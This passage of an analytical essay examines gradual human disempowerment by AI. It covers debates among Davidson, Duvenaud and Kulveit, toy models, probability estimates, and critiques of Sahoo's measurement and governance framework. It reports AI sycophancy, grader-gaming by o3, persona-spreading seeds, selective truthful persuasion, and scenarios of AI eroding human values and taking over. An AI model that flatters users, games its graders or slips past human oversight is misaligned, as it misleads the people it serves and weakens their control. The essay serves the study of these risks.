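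Davidson also imagined a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. The AI that most people use becomes more accurate about things anyone can verify but plays down future dangers. People come to say that they don't care what happens in twenty years, or that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as a human's, because saying so makes them feel better about what they are doing to keep up.

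He found the version in which alignment is solved coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't consider it a large threat. AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and he thought this might carry over to other subjects. Employees would want the truth for themselves, and companies could run truthful models internally. He didn't expect market pressure against honesty to be so strong that nobody would hear a warning.

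The hope that honesty will carry over is the weakest of these reasons. OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader as training went on, which would make it truthful only where the grader rewards truth, and chatbots still tend to side with the user when giving personal advice. His point about employees is stronger, but OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 gives it mixed support. The company released the update despite some testers' doubts, then began withdrawing it within days. A company can evidently correct a fault that embarrasses it in public, but the fault in Davidson's scenario is one that customers enjoy and competitors share.

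His case for waiting has a similar gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have handed over their authority. Slow change gives people time to respond only if somebody is measuring it. It may be sensible to delay choosing remedies until the problem is clearer, but measurement can't wait, because nobody can go back and record what people believed before they relied on AI.

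### Could a small budget keep human-friendly ideas alive?

The reader who brought up the English kings also made a more hopeful argument, using Voltaire as an example. The court of Louis XVI read him even though he was hostile to its privileges. Courtiers might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered the aristocracy, but there was none. AI could make such alternatives available. Suppose groups that favor human interests pay for 1 percent of the AI systems that make content, and groups that want to hand power to AI pay for 99 percent. If a small budget is enough to make content nearly as engaging as it can be, the two sides' content will be about equally entertaining, and people can choose the side they prefer.

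Whether this works depends on how quickly extra money stops helping. Suppose the appeal of a side's content is R/(R + h), where R is the side's budget and h is the budget at which content reaches half its maximum appeal. The smaller side has a budget of 1 and the larger side has 99. If h is 0.1, the smaller side's appeal is 0.91 and the larger side's is 0.999, so they compete almost equally. If h is 10, the smaller side's appeal is 0.09 and the larger side's is 0.91, so the smaller side can barely compete.

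Nobody knows which case is more realistic, though the first seems more likely given the finding that a small model can learn to persuade about as well as a much larger one. The argument shows that the side producing the most culture won't necessarily win. But the smaller side's content may still not reach people, because whoever controls the ranking algorithm decides what they see. If people choose whatever immediately appeals to them, "human-friendly" content could also be as flattering and inaccurate as the content it competes with.

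The same reader hopes that Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right, and that AI would persuade people to give up power only if they should. The experiments on conspiracy theories offer little support for this hope, since truth had no consistent advantage in them.

When 80,000 Hours put Davidson's point about demand to Duvenaud, he agreed that there would be a niche for culture that humans liked as long as humans had resources. He expected it to be tiny compared with the culture that AI systems made for one another, and to survive only if that larger world left it alone. He also thought that keeping some power would make people a target. If human votes or vetoes still mattered, there would be immense pressure in favor of AI systems that could change people's minds or get votes of their own. Once people had lost that power, he thought, nobody would gain much by persuading them.

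### Can the economy, the state and culture rescue one another?

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that the economy, the state and culture can't rescue one another if all three are weakening together. He thinks conversations about his scenario often resemble a shell game, where the pea is never under the shell the player picks. If people lose their jobs, someone says, the state will tax AI and share out the money. If the state stops needing its citizens, they will vote it out. If culture leads the voters astray, their wealth will let them pay for something better. Each answer depends on a system that the next question puts in doubt. Kulveit adds that researchers often accept the economic part and then avoid thinking about the other two, or leave the whole problem to future AI.

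Davidson countered by asking why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't keep one another working well, if they affect one another so strongly and all three serve people fairly well now.

A toy model shows what each of them gets right. In the model, people's influence over each of the three systems has a score from 0 to 100, and every decade each score moves halfway toward the average of the other two.

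| Starting scores for economy, state and culture | After ten years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| 40, 100, 100 | 70, 85, 85 | 80, 80, 80 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 |

In the second case, the healthy systems repair most of the damage but lose some strength. In the third, no system can repair another, as Kulveit says. But the first row stays at 100 indefinitely, so the connections between the systems don't start a decline. Something has to weaken all three at about the same time. AI would do that if it replaced people at work, in government and in making culture faster than they could respond. Kulveit's argument therefore refutes a defense that relies on each system in turn, but Davidson can still doubt that all three will weaken at once.

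The co-author who described the hundred-year bargain said the most worrying connection was cultural, through the idea that people should hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could spread this idea even while people were still rich. This was a substantial concession, because he had begun by arguing that people who stayed wealthy would probably keep control of their culture. He still thought the handover would be harmful only if the AI systems were misaligned enough.

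### How likely do they think it is?

There are few estimates, and each covers something different. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This ratio gives no probability by itself. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* (2025) mentions an estimated 10 percent likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. A tenth of that is 1 percent, but coups are only one way for power to become concentrated, so his guess may well imply a higher figure.

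His comparison also leaves out much of this scenario. If nearly everyone lost touch with reality while a few hundred owners and officials kept control, he would count that as concentration of power. He also leaves out cases with mildly misaligned AI, which he finds more plausible.

Duvenaud's estimate is much higher. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are still alive. His figure covers both sudden takeovers and gradual disempowerment, although Wiblin had asked him to separate them. He thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of control, such as a coup or a failure of alignment.

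He also said his figure would be only 5 to 10 percent if he saw intrinsic value in the flourishing of whatever beings won the competition. So at least 60 of his 70 to 80 percentage points depend on which futures he counts as good. Someone like Matthew Barnett, who welcomes a flourishing AI civilization, could accept all of Duvenaud's predictions and be far less worried.

| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Likelihood |
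|---|---|---|
| Davidson | All humans lose power although alignment is solved | A tenth of that of extreme concentration of power or catastrophe from misaligned AI |
| The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coups | 10% over 30 years |
| Duvenaud | Loss of almost everything he values, suddenly or gradually | 70–80% by 2100 |
| Duvenaud | The same, if the winners' flourishing counted as good | 5–10% |

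*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gives no number, but it treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if AI is aligned with its users and developers, and describes humans as unlikely to survive it for long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back, so a century of delusion from which people recovered would not qualify.

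All these figures are personal judgments, not calculations from a model or a record of similar cases. None of them is an estimate of the chance that AI will erode people's values while leaving them rich and in office.

### How would anyone measure the drift?

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Most proposals start with measurement. The most detailed proposal is Sahoo's Cultural Pluralistic Governance Framework. It would use an index of human influence over culture, citizens' assemblies, legal standards for AI products and an international body. The index is a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1. The table explains each number and gives invented values for one country.

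| Part of the index | Formula | What the symbols mean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 − Σ αA | A is AI's share of people's attention in a field such as music, and α is the weight of that field | 0.6 |
| Selection | Σ rH / Σ r | H is the share of decisions about what a channel shows that people meaningfully oversee, and r is the channel's reach | 0.5 |
| Participation | ρₕₕ / (ρₕₕ + ρₕₐ) | ρₕₕ is the share of social time people spend with people, and ρₕₐ the share they spend with AI | 0.8 |
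| Diversity | min(1, S_AI / S_base) | S_AI and S_base measure the variety of AI-made culture and of human-made culture | 0.9 |

With equal weights, this country's index is 0.7. If any part of the index fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months, regulators would have to hold a review, and the companies deploying the AI systems would have to justify themselves.

Sahoo argues that, with this in place, cultural problems could not spread to politics and the economy for longer than one review period without being detected. That is too optimistic, because a slow decline could pass every annual check. If the trigger were a fall of 5 points in a year, participation could fall by 4 points a year for ten years, from 80 to 40, without setting it off. Sahoo also mentions warning thresholds, which would catch this decline if somebody set them at fixed levels and didn't change them.

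The diversity score can improve even as human-made culture becomes less varied. If the variety of AI-made culture stays at 2 units while that of human-made culture falls from 4 units to 2, the score doubles from 0.5 to 1. Sahoo notices this problem and wants the assemblies to adjust the standard. Under the selection score, oversight counts as meaningful only if the overseers overrule the algorithm often enough, so they might reject good recommendations just to keep their overrule rate high.

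A more basic difficulty is that the index measures who makes and chooses culture, which is weak evidence of whether that culture is any good. The Xhosa would have scored a perfect 1 for production, selection and participation in 1856, when a prophecy led many of them to start killing their cattle, which caused a famine. A country where people asked a truthful chatbot about vaccines instead of a misinformed cousin would score lower on participation.

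*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticizes many proposed measures on similar grounds. Programmers who let AI write all their code may be getting exactly what they want. Someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons has very little power, however much the device can do. The post suggests interviewing users, asking whether they can predict what a system will do, and sending overseers decisions they ought to reject, to see whether they are rubber-stamping. A commenter pointed out that this last test would miss institutions whose staff spot the error but do nothing because they fear liability.

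Measuring single conversations can't fill the gap alone. Sharma and colleagues regard the distortions they found in Claude conversations as different from gradual disempowerment, which is more lasting and built into institutions. But they describe how one could lead to the other. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their work expresses different values from what people would produce without AI, important work will move away from human values even though humans still do part of it. Researchers could look for this now by giving the same task to people with and without AI and comparing the values in the results.

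Duvenaud told Wiblin about two other projects. One of his co-authors was helping to design a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would first require defining what it means for a group to want something and not get it. Duvenaud was helping to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. Researchers would ask it how likely headlines from 1940 were, improve their method until it gave good answers, and then use the same method with a current model to forecast the 2030s. Testing forecasts against the past is a good idea, but a method that works on a period when people made all the culture may fail once AI makes most of it.

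### Could developers train the problem away?

Developers could remove harmful or repetitive machine-written text before training on it. Sahoo proposes that outside auditors check the mix of cultures in training data and require companies to correct it. Sahoo also wants tools that look inside a model to see whether it has merged several cultures' ideas into one. These tools might reveal a problem before it shows in the model's answers.

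Filtering training data would help against known hazards, such as the seeds that users wrote to spread spiral personas. But a filter could miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list, because it looks human, and some traits may pass between models in text that never mentions them. Filtering also does nothing about ideas that agents pass to one another after training. Removing all machine-written text would discard AI's discoveries along with its mistakes. And data could pass an audit for its mix of languages and traditions while being full of falsehoods.

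Another remedy is to reward AI systems for what users think of their advice much later. OpenAI promised to move toward this after its sycophantic update. Ratings collected after two years would have come too late to change GPT-4o, though they could have helped train its successors. Delayed ratings would also miss changes in people's values. After a year of gossip, the woman who used to like documentaries would give the system the highest rating, because she would be judging it by her new tastes.

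Developers could ask her at the start what she wants to become and judge the system by her answer. This would protect people who have thought about the matter, but it would also hold them to plans they later had good reason to drop. Asking her both before and after seems better than relying on either answer alone, though someone would still have to look closely at cases where her answers conflict and decide them.

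AI built to seek the truth comes closest to Davidson's solution. The trials on conspiracy theories show that such AI can correct people, but also that a model can mislead them by choosing which true facts to present. Developers would therefore have to reward balance as well as accuracy, and balance is harder to check, particularly where experts disagree. A larger difficulty, which Davidson's own scenario includes, is that truthful AI helps only those who choose to use it. He suggests elsewhere in his notes that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. If a public body paid for it, the AI wouldn't have to flatter people to win customers, but that body could be tempted to make it flatter the government.

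### Who would steer culture, and by what right?

Sahoo's framework would limit what AI may do in culture as well as measure it. Companies would have to show that a new class of cultural application was safe and get approval before releasing it. Companies that make companion apps, for instance, would have to tell users that the companion is artificial, avoid designs that exploit loneliness, and refer users who became dependent to human help. Companies whose AI makes creative work would have to share licensing revenue with human artists, and communities could refuse to let developers train on their cultural materials.

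Rules against exploiting loneliness target a specific harm, and regulators could enforce them without deciding which ideas are good. Requiring approval in advance goes much further. Sahoo points out that an application can't do damage while it awaits approval, but the wait also delays any good it could do. Such a rule might have kept GPT-4o's flattery from the public, but it might also have delayed the chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. It resembles the licensing of printing presses, which governments once used to silence their critics.

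The authority behind these rules would be permanent citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lottery and replaced regularly. Courts could review their decisions, but officials could not simply set them aside. Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and diaspora groups would have guaranteed seats, in proportion to their "cultural stake, not their electoral weight." Someone would have to work out how large each group's stake is and who belongs to which community. Sahoo admits that this could freeze identities that are changing and contested, that organized interests could capture the assemblies, and that many countries lack the means to run them.

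Sahoo also accepts that a community might freely choose more AI in its culture, which would lower its score on the index. Under the framework, the community could make that choice but would keep the means to reverse it. Sahoo's reflexivity problem applies here, because AI could also change what the members of an assembly want. Acting early helps at first, but in fifty years every member will have grown up in the culture they are supposed to judge. Strict rules written now would protect them from drift but also impose the tastes of the 2020s on them. Letting them rewrite the rules would avoid imposing those tastes, but the rules would then drift along with the members.

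International competition makes all of this harder, especially because AI content crosses borders easily. Sahoo proposes an international body whose members would recognize one another's standards, so companies that follow the rules would gain access to a larger market. Votes would depend on cultural diversity, not on wealth or AI capacity. That would keep small cultures from being outvoted, but it would give the countries that build most of the AI little reason to join.

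If society left culture alone, AI companies would still steer it. Duvenaud observes that people used to fight over Wikipedia to set the accepted story on a controversial subject, and now they compete over how ChatGPT frames it. OpenAI and its rivals make these framing choices constantly, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o without a public vote. A company can say that its customers are free to leave. That is a fair reason to let it decide a chatbot's tone, but a poor reason to let it influence customers in ways they can't see.

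Duvenaud thinks that roughly the people alive now should get to decide the future, including whether to share it with other kinds of minds. He thinks lasting good outcomes probably require strong global coordination, which frightens him because a mistake could then become permanent. Davidson, by contrast, considers humans selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and worries that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

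Some rules wouldn't require officials to decide what people should believe or value. Governments could require companies to let independent researchers study how chatbots affect people over several years, and to let users take their history to a competitor. They could also keep any one company from supplying most of a country's advice. These rules would make a harmful change easier to see and reverse, but they would do much less about a change that nearly everyone had come to like.
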